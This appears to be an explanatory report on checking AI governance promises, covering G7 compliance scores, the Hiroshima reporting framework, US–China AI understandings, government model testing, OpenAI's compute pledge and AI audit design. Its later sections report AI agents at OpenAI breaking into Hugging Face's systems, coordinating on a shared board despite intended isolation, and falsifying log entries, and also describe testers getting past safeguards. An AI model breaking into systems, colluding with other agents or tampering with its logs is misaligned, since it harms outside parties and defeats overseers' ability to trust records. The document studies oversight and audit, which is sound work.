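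The bar for full marks can be low. The analysts of the promise on AI and work defined "ensure" as making something certain to happen, then gave full marks for any four strong actions, whether or not they made anything certain. For a 2025 promise on skills for jobs in quantum technology, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's team defined "promote" so that a government could renew old efforts and "should not have to" start a new initiative. The team's first evidence for Canada's full marks is a grant of 656,053 Canadian dollars to a project for women with episodic disabilities, and its description of the project doesn't mention quantum technology. The team also states the threshold for partial compliance twice, once as one strong action and once as two, so two careful scorers could give the same country different marks.

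These scores cover what governments do and give little indication of whether it works. The Global Governance Program calls government action "first-order compliance" and treats its results as a separate question. A score of 100% is therefore evidence for a claim about activity rather than results.

A high compliance score is also weak evidence that the summit caused the activity. The group's analysts are meant to look for conscious new effort, and they give more weight to actions clearly linked to the summit. But a government that fulfils a promise by chance can still count as complying. A member that had already done what it promised before the summit normally gets full marks if it does not reverse it. A country that ratified a treaty in 2020 could thus earn +1 in 2026 for a promise to ratify it.

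This rule is defensible because ministers seldom say why they acted, so a strict test of cause would leave many scores blank, and because keeping a policy that others are abandoning is a real decision. But it leaves the scores without a baseline. To get one, an observer can sort the listed actions by the date the government first announced them. If most were under way before the summit, she can report that the member complied but that the promise probably changed little.

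In March 2026 Kirton added an adjustment for easy promises to the manual. Commitments to "sustain", "support" or "continue" something require members to do no more than before, so he classes them as low in ambition and halves their scores. Commitments to "adopt", "promote" or "implement" something require more and keep their full scores. At the interim stage, the 12 ambitious commitments from Kananaskis averaged 78%, and the 8 others averaged 35% after halving. The combined score is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 35, or 61%, compared with 75% before the adjustment.

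Kirton then treats the 35% as what governments actually achieved, and finds it paradoxical that they kept the harder promises far more often than the easier ones. But the 35% is low because he halved it. Without the halving it is about 70%, and the gap shrinks from 43 points to 8. The adjustment is also only as reliable as the verbs used to classify the promises. "Promote" counts as ambitious, although the group's analysts let members satisfy it with old efforts. Of the two AI promises from Kananaskis, the one to "sustain" investment would fall from 88% to 44%, while the one to "adopt" AI in energy systems would stay at 88%, even if it was no harder to keep than the first.

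### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The promise that scored 100% in 2023 was to set up the Hiroshima AI Process. The process produced the code of conduct that the leaders had asked for, aimed at organisations that develop advanced AI, but the score doesn't show whether developers follow it. In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, for tools and mechanisms for "monitoring the application" of the code by organisations that adopt it voluntarily, according to the timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The OECD piloted a reporting framework that year, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

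The framework is an online questionnaire. As OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* explains, its questions follow the code's 11 actions, and organisations describe their practices and policies on each. The subjects include safety research, technical standards and safeguards for the data that goes into a model. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Databricks were among the organisations on the task force that informed the framework's design. These companies know what a developer can realistically report, but they also had input into questions they might later have to answer.

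Nobody checks the answers organisations give in the questionnaire. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* points out that an organisation that completes it gets recognition under the framework's brand even if its facts are wrong or its risk management is poor. The framework's website explains that the brand isn't an endorsement, but a customer who sees the brand on a company's website may not know that.

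An observer can check a company's claim that it "reports under the Hiroshima framework" by finding its completed questionnaire, but this confirms only that the company answered. The answers are more useful as dated statements on fixed subjects. The observer can compare them with the company's safety framework and its earlier answers, and ask about any differences. For example, if a company tells the OECD that outsiders test all its models, but its own policy promises such tests only "where appropriate", one of the two texts needs correcting.

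The governments' own commitments weakened over time. The ministers had asked for monitoring but got a self-report. In 2024 the leaders promised to develop the brand, and in 2025 they promised to "raise awareness" of the framework. Under the Toronto method, members could earn full marks on both later promises even if nobody monitored whether any developer followed the code. Tech Policy Press suggests that the G7 set up a council with members from different sectors to review the answers, and that governments require AI developers in their countries to report, either through legislation or as a condition of public contracts and funding.

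### Three promises from the AI summits

The Toronto group's regular reports cover the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies, but not the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. An observer can use the same steps to check the promises made at those summits. Three of these promises show how much they vary in how hard they are to check.

At Bletchley in November 2023, governments backed a report on the state of the science of AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They kept their promise to produce it. After an interim version at Seoul, the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. This is easy to verify because anyone can download the editions and check their dates, and governments had no joint report of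 this kind before Bletchley. It is much harder to tell whether governments used the report, which was not part of the promise, though an observer could search for references to it in their laws, consultations and official guidance.

At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent that included plans for a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test AI. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began with ten members, so at least one of the 11 signatories was not among them. An observer scoring each signatory would need the membership list to see which had joined.

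The network has since changed its name. The Paris Declaration calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which leaves out both "safety" and "institutes". The declaration lists it among "existing networks" without giving its history, so a reader could mistake it for a second body, and a government could count it as a second achievement.

A new name proves neither that the old promise has lapsed nor that it continues. An official statement that one body succeeded the other would settle the legal question, and so would two membership lists that match. But the same members can meet under a new name to do less. The Seoul plans named five areas of cooperation, and each needs its own evidence:

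| Area of cooperation planned at Seoul | What would show that the work continues |
|---|---|
| Coordination and efficiency | A current membership list and the dates of recent meetings |
| Research, testing and guidance | A joint test or a shared method published since the change of name |
| Sharing information | A public description of what members exchange, even if the content stays private |
| Monitoring harm and safety incidents from AI | A joint incident record, or a named body that keeps one |
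| Shared technical resources | Tools or data that several members use |

The fourth area deserves the closest look because measurement, evaluation and science readily cover testing models and developing methods, but not obviously keeping track of accidents. The Paris signatories deal with incidents in a different part of their text, where they refer to strengthening "existing reporting arrangements" but don't mention the network. If the network had been running a shared system for monitoring incidents, one would expect them to build on it. This is only a hint, because diplomats leave things out for many reasons, but an observer could start by asking the members whether such a system exists.

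**Shared risk thresholds.** Also at Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared thresholds for frontier AI, and to identify when a model's abilities could pose severe risks. Freshfields gives as examples a model that could help somebody acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. The United States and the United Kingdom took part, but China did not. The group aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit in February 2025.

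Here the observer has to show that something is missing, which is harder than showing that it exists. The best evidence is what the same governments promised later. Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all joined the Seoul statement and later signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026, 21 months after the Paris target date. In the declaration they still promise to establish a common framework. They name existing efforts they want to build on, including the companies' own commitments from Seoul, but no thresholds agreed between governments. Governments that already had shared thresholds would have had good reason to mention them. These five had probably not agreed any, although unpublished drafts may exist.

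Since the Seoul summit, some companies have published their own risk thresholds, as they promised there. The claim that "risk thresholds followed from Seoul" is therefore true of those companies, and an observer should ask whose thresholds the speaker means. Each company chooses its own thresholds, whereas the governments planned to set common ones.

The governments may say in their defence that they only "aimed" to have proposals ready. The group of countries involved has also kept changing. Kirton notes that the United States and the United Kingdom rejected the statement issued at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the proposals were due. The United States did not sign the November 2026 declaration either. A common threshold would have limited effect without the country where most leading developers are based, so the other governments may have seen little point in finishing the work.

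Suppose an observer scored the three promises on the Toronto scale. The report gets +1. The network gets +1 for its creation, if she leaves aside what it does now. The thresholds get 0 if she finds records of governments working on proposals, and −1 if she finds none. The average is then 83% or 67%. Either figure would look respectable, but it would hide the fact that governments have not visibly kept their promise on thresholds, the only one of the three that could have required a developer to stop. She should therefore publish the three scores separately.

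## Assessing claims that have no published text

Leaders sometimes announce an agreement without publishing a document, so observers have no clauses to score. They can start with the readouts, each government's own summary of the meeting, and note any point that only one side states. They can then work out what the agreement would oblige people to do later, look for signs that those people did it, and grade the claim by who has confirmed it and how.

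### Two readouts that agree

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese foreign ministry's readout included the same commitment, and both governments added that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The two governments are unlikely to have written such similar wording independently, which is good evidence that officials had negotiated it.

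The new commitment was mostly China's. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had taken similar positions, but China had not. The commitment covers only those decisions, not the AI systems that might analyse radar data and warn a president of incoming missiles. Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance.

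### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

The two governments' accounts of Xi's visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September 2026, agree on less. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. Hours later the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua then published China's list of outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

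Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ on three smaller points:

| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November | In November 2026 |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI" | The leaders agreed to it | Not on the list |

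The names matter mainly to someone searching for later evidence, who needs to use both. The third row is more useful for assessing the claims. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed on the term, yet China used "AI" throughout its own list. It is safe to conclude only that the United States says they agreed. Before the summit, Trump had also written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi then publicly called for keeping AI under human control in his remarks at the White House. He may have agreed with Trump in private, but one leader's description of the other's views is poor evidence of them.

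Some points appear only in China's account. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, the Chinese foreign ministry reported Xi as saying that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. An American official would have good reason to leave that out, because Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips.

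The word "first" also needs care. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) covers a 24 September briefing at which a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The headline mentions the mechanism only in connection with future communication, so readers could think these were the first AI talks of any kind. Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, so the 2026 talks were the first only under this mechanism. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published three days before the briefing, avoids the problem because it does not call the talks the first.

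Neither government said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The comparison some people had drawn with the Cold War "red telephone" is generous, because the United States and the Soviet Union published the 1963 memorandum that set up their hotline, along with an annex describing its equipment and cable route.

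Speaking in New York on 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had listed different topics in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Citing someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, it expected the November talks to cover how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. Only the incident channel appears in both descriptions. The difference does not prove a dispute, because an expectation is not an agreed agenda and the commentary's source is unnamed. But if Bessent later announces progress on testing, an observer should check whether China mentions testing at all.

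### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

The closest passage on the Chinese side is in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This does not confirm Bessent's claim. The sentence is about AI in general and does not mention armed forces, Xinhua presents it as Xi's own view, and Xi had said almost the same thing in Washington eight weeks earlier. Xinhua uses "the two sides agreed" in the same account for a plan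 to build a relationship of "strategic stability", but not for AI.

News summaries can blur that distinction. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* cites the Chinese readout as the source for a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. In Xinhua's English version of the readout, only Xi calls for more cooperation.

Many outlets reported the military understanding, but their reports all trace back to Bessent's CNBC interview. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report of the interview, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* carried Bloomberg's report of it, and VOA also relied on it. Because wide coverage can make a claim with one source look well confirmed, an observer should count sources by tracing each report back to the person who first made the claim.

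Trump's separate statement on 20 November comes closer to a second source. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, quotes him as saying that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He did not describe the guardrails or say when they would apply. His words support the claim that the leaders discussed limits on AI, but not that they settled anything about military decisions.

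Bessent was well placed to know, since he leads on relations with China for the US government and was with Trump when the Shenzhen meeting began. But he was also presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements, which gave him a reason to make a friendly exchange sound firmer than it was. China did not dispute his account, although it is willing to contradict American ones. That same month, its foreign ministry publicly called the spying accusations surrounding Nvidia's chief executive "groundless". Its silence is weak evidence for Bessent's account, because a government loses little by leaving a vague, flattering claim alone.

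Bessent also gave more than one version, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the second version, a drone could choose and attack a target unaided as long as nobody considered the attack major. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of the Lima statement, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

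### Looking for the acts an agreement requires

A working agreement usually leaves traces, even if its text is secret. For example, Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to create a US–China Board of Trade, which began operating in late September. Officials held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The board's farm working group met in Beijing ten days later, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). China's commerce ministry announced both meetings.

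For the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff. An observer can look for a reporting rule in each country, a published definition of an incident, and a named office in each government. On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian similarly argued that the arrangement could not remain a verbal promise and needed deadlines and consequences for failing to report.

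The Board of Trade took about four months to start operating and six to hold a meeting. At that pace, a channel agreed in late September would show its first public signs between late January and late March 2027, so a lack of public signs in December would prove little. AI may well take longer. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance.

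The promised November exchange is a better early test because it has a date. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. One newspaper's report of a plan doesn't show that the session happened, so an observer should wait for either government to announce that it did. She should also decide beforehand what counts as the exchange, because a government could describe the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen that way and so keep its promise without any meeting of experts.

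The Shenzhen understanding is harder to trace because the United States could honour it without changing anything. Since 2012 a US Defense Department directive has required that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons. Any written trace would most likely appear in one of two documents the governments have already promised. In September their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and in Shenzhen the leaders agreed to draw up their strategic stability plan. If both are published and neither mentions human involvement in military decisions, Bessent's claim will look much weaker.

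At the end of November 2026, the claims could be graded as follows:

| Claim | American source | Chinese source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control of nuclear use (2024) | White House readout | Foreign ministry readout | Both sides, in writing |
| A dialogue and an incident channel | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes | Both sides, in writing |
| The leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence" | White House fact sheet | None | One side, in writing |
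| Humans take part in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | None | One side, spoken |
| A dialogue session on 27 November | None named | None named | One newspaper |

The grade measures how well sources confirm that the parties made the agreement, not whether they are keeping it. The 2024 statement has the best possible grade, but no outsider knows how either country has set up its nuclear command systems.

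### Government access to models

Comparing accounts also works for agreements between governments and companies. For the testing arrangement that developers joined at Bletchley, the British government published a chair's summary of the session, not an agreement that each company had signed.

In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the reporters that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. This on-the-record remark from one of the parties is stronger evidence than the unnamed sources usual in such stories. It also suggests that the cause may have been that nobody had worked out how to fit the tests into a release schedule, rather than bad faith.

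In May 2024 the institute published test results for five models, identified only by colour, that their developers had already released. The results showed that the institute could run tests, but not that it had seen any model before release. That month the House of Commons science committee said it was concerned by reports that the institute had not been given access, and asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

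Evidence of early access first appeared in June, when Anthropic said that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In August the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to major new models before and after release. It did not publish the agreements, so outsiders could not see how much notice the companies had to give, whether testers could ask for a model without its safeguards, or whether testers could delay a release.

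The two institutes then published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, and on OpenAI's o1, in December. These disclosed much more. Each named the model and described tests of its biological, hacking and software engineering abilities, with comparisons to earlier models. The first also covered safeguards, and American testers reported that they could get around most of those they tried. The reports came out 28 and 13 days after the models did, so the public could read them only once the models were in use.

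Both reports include the caveat that the testers had limited time and resources, but neither includes the testers' access agreement. Two reports also can't show how many other models the companies released without government testing. To estimate the number, an observer can list every major model each company released after signing and mark those for which the company or the testers mention government testing. An unmarked model is a reason to ask the company about testing, but it doesn't prove a breach.

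Statements from two AI companies in September 2025 made it clearer whether testing had changed anything. OpenAI said that American testers had found security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent and that it had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said it had restructured some of its safeguards after government testers found a way past them. These are self-reports, but they concern specific flaws, so the testers could have contradicted them.

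### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A promise of resources looks easy to check because it includes a number. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years.

Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become secondary to products. Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had by then dissolved the team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied publicly to Leike that the company had much more to do and was committed to doing it. His reply neither confirmed nor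 denied the shortfall.

The company gave a fuller response after five US senators asked in July 2024 whether it would honour the pledge. It said it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team.

OpenAI's 2023 announcement promised 20% of a fixed stock of computing power to one research problem, while the 2024 version covers a larger total and counts a wider range of work. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and had 400 a few years later. The first pledge could mean 20 units in each of four years or, if the 20% was the total for the whole period, only 5 units a year. The second could mean 80 units, but filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT might use up most of them. OpenAI could therefore more than meet the second pledge and still break the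 first.

Fortune's sources were in a good position to know what the team had asked for and what it got, and Leike's public complaint supported their account. But the sources had little way of knowing what the rest of the company devoted to safety, so their evidence is strong on the 2023 pledge and weak on the 2024 version. They may also have shared a grievance, and several people from one team are closer to one source than to six independent ones. OpenAI could resolve most of the doubt by publishing how much computing power it used for safety research each quarter and what it counted as safety research.

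### Other routes to hidden facts

Leaks and former employees can reveal things that official accounts would leave out. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied the claim, then confirmed it after the article was published.

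Insiders choose what to disclose, and people who leave angry are more likely to talk than those who stay content. An insider's account is most reliable on what she saw herself and least reliable on why managers acted as they did. It may also describe a practice that has changed since she left. Silence from former staff can mislead too. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce them. Before that month, outsiders could infer very little from the lack of complaints from former staff, and how much they can infer now depends partly on legal protection for whistleblowers.

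Questions from legislators are slower, but the answers are on the record. British ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to resign, so they are much more likely to give a narrow answer than to lie outright. "The institute has tested models from several leading developers" would be true even if each test took place after release. Legislators should therefore ask for one fact at a time, such as how many models the institute received before release in a given year. The senators who wrote to OpenAI got a useful answer because they asked about a specific number.

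Freedom of information laws let anyone request documents from public bodies, including the British and American institutes, but not from the companies. Both countries exempt commercial secrets and material whose release would endanger national security, which covers much of what an observer wants. A request for the date and title of each access agreement is more likely to succeed than a request for its text. A refusal can also help, because an official who withholds a named document has confirmed that it exists. The reply "we hold no such information" does not prove that something never happened, though it is often read that way. Another department may hold the document, or the request may have used the wrong name for it, which is easy to do when two governments call the same dialogue by different names.

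Courts can compel people to hand over internal emails and testify under oath, and witnesses who lie risk prosecution. Documents that a court has made the other side produce are among the best evidence an outsider can get. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, though reporters often quote it as if a court had accepted them. Even genuine exhibits can mislead a reader who sees only one side's selection, because each side picks the ones that help it. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk filed early emails to argue that the company had abandoned its mission. OpenAI published others to argue that he had supported its plans to raise money by becoming a business.

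All of these routes work much better in Washington and London than in Beijing. If documents about the Shenzhen understanding ever come out, they will probably come from the American side, and may well show that the United States failed to keep it. That would not be evidence that China kept it any better.

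## What an independent audit of a company requires

In an audit, an outside party examines a company's unpublished evidence on a set question and states a conclusion. Leaks, parliamentary questions and lawsuits reveal only what someone happens to hand over. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let several outside teams examine their unpublished records, but the terms varied so much that two reviews by "independent evaluators" can prove very different things.

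### The parts of an audit

An audit begins with a claim that the company's managers are willing to sign and that is precise enough to check, such as "In 2026 we finished every test in our safety framework before any customer could use the model." The managers have to make the claim themselves, because an auditor who wrote it would be judging her own work.

The auditor then needs criteria, the standard against which she judges the claim. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, in which an outsider assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. A company whose thresholds are too high for any model to reach could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review. Anthropic and G42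 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews when the paper appeared.

How far an auditor can test a company's claim depends on her access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors see training and testing logs, records of computing power, incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs, and models with and without their safeguards, and that they interview staff. These sources make up for each other's weaknesses. A log can show that a test ran on 3 March, but the auditor needs the model to repeat the test and check the result. Staff might tell her that managers had already set the launch date by then, which the log wouldn't show.

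The auditor also has to be free of the company's control. Besides paying her fee, a company can shape the conclusion by choosing the auditor, narrowing the question, deciding whom she may interview, or keeping a veto over publication. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, to work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry.

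The auditor's conclusion should state how confident she is and what she accepted without checking. The public version can leave out secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted copy to everyone else. A public conclusion can be useful without revealing what the tests found, for example, "We chose 20 of the 40 releases at random, and the company had tested 19 of them before launch."

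Anyone designing a compliance review also has to decide when it takes place and how a finding of non-compliance will affect the company's development and release of models. One company might have a consultancy read its documents once a year and report privately to the board. Another might give a specialist team access to its logs and staff before each major launch, publish the verdict, and delay the launch if the team finds a breach. Both companies could announce that an independent third party had reviewed their compliance.

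### Checking forty releases by looking at ten

Auditors rarely have time to examine everything, so it matters how they choose what to examine. Suppose a company says it tested all 40 of its releases beforehand, but it skipped 4. An auditor examines 10 releases at random. The chance that the first was tested is 36 in 40. If it was, the chance that the second was too is 35 in 39, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives her about a 30% chance of missing the false claim.

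| Releases examined, out of 40 | Chance of missing all 4 violations | Chance of missing a single violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 75% |
| 15 | 14% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 37 | 0% | 7.5% |

Increasing the sample size quickly raises the chance of catching a company that often skips tests, but even a large sample can miss a single lapse. If 9 of the 40 releases had gone untested, a random sample of 10 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds no lapses in a sample of 10 can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 10 releases went untested, which is a much weaker claim than the company's own.

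These calculations assume that the auditor picks the releases. If the company picks them, it can, without forging any records, show her up to 36 releases that it did test, and she will find no violations. Partial control by the company also weakens the audit. Suppose it gives her a list of 30 releases "with complete records" that includes only one of the four violations. If she picks 10 of those 30 at random, her chance of finding no violations rises from 30% to 67%.

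The auditor also has to check that the company's list of releases is complete. If the company leaves off the 4 untested releases, she could examine all 36 others and report a perfect record. To prevent that, she can compile her own list from product announcements, customers' accounts and records of computing power.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit can rule out. The costs are their own loose estimates.

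| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What she could detect | What she could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Remote use of several versions of one system, some documents, a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; concealment |
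| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some access to models' inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppiness; favourable results picked out of many; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; collusion; tampered hardware |
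| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independently chosen teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

A level 1 auditor could say almost nothing about the 40 releases, because she studies one system and relies on the company's statements for much of the rest. At level 2 she could examine the logs for a sample of the releases, but she would have to assume that the sample was representative and that nobody was deceiving her. At level 3 she would watch release decisions as the company made them. At level 4 she could also rule out that the company had hidden any releases beyond the 40.

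In January 2026 the researchers recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year with some investment, and levels 3 and 4 possibly in 2027. They acknowledged that a level 1 examination would not count as an audit under the standards of some other industries. Some of the proposal's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and so have an interest in the growth of auditing. That interest justifies some caution about the recommendation to buy more audits, but not rejecting the levels.

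### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the work in unusual detail, so readers can judge how much the findings prove.

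The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had requested one of them, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour, and a finding that it had could spread the blame. They also agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, whether the incident was part of a pattern, and how good the company's investigation and repairs were.

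OpenAI planned a two-day visit and then invited the team back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could not tell how many agents stayed out of the attack. METR pointed this out, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. The investigators then revised their report substantially.

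With the fuller records, they could confirm that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They could also read the agents' recorded reasoning and question nine OpenAI researchers. Few outsiders have had such direct evidence of what happened inside an AI company.

The investigators relied on OpenAI's statements for other facts. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They could request data but not search the company's systems. OpenAI estimated that the records of the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages on that system. The investigators found this consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully. According to The Decoder, METR believes that a thorough investigation would need complete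 transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. This investigation did not include a search of the training data.

The logs were not fully reliable because some agents had tampered with them. The investigators found small falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and could not rule out having missed others. Auditors normally worry that a company has altered its records, but at an AI company the system under examination may have altered them. There was also so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

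OpenAI could redact any unpublished information except the high-level scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators opened their report by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Every audit report with redactions should include a similar statement, since readers otherwise can't tell whether a redaction hides a password or a finding.

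Evaluators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to be polite even if they are unpaid. METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

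### Reviews of companies' risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and gives METR unpublished material to check the argument. METR received an unredacted copy of the report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In an earlier review of a 2025 pilot report, METR judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately.

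A company can reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse answers, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. Evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

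In a review published on 5 November 2026, METR's researchers checked Anthropic's argument and also made their own measurement. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's researchers examined training data, records of computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

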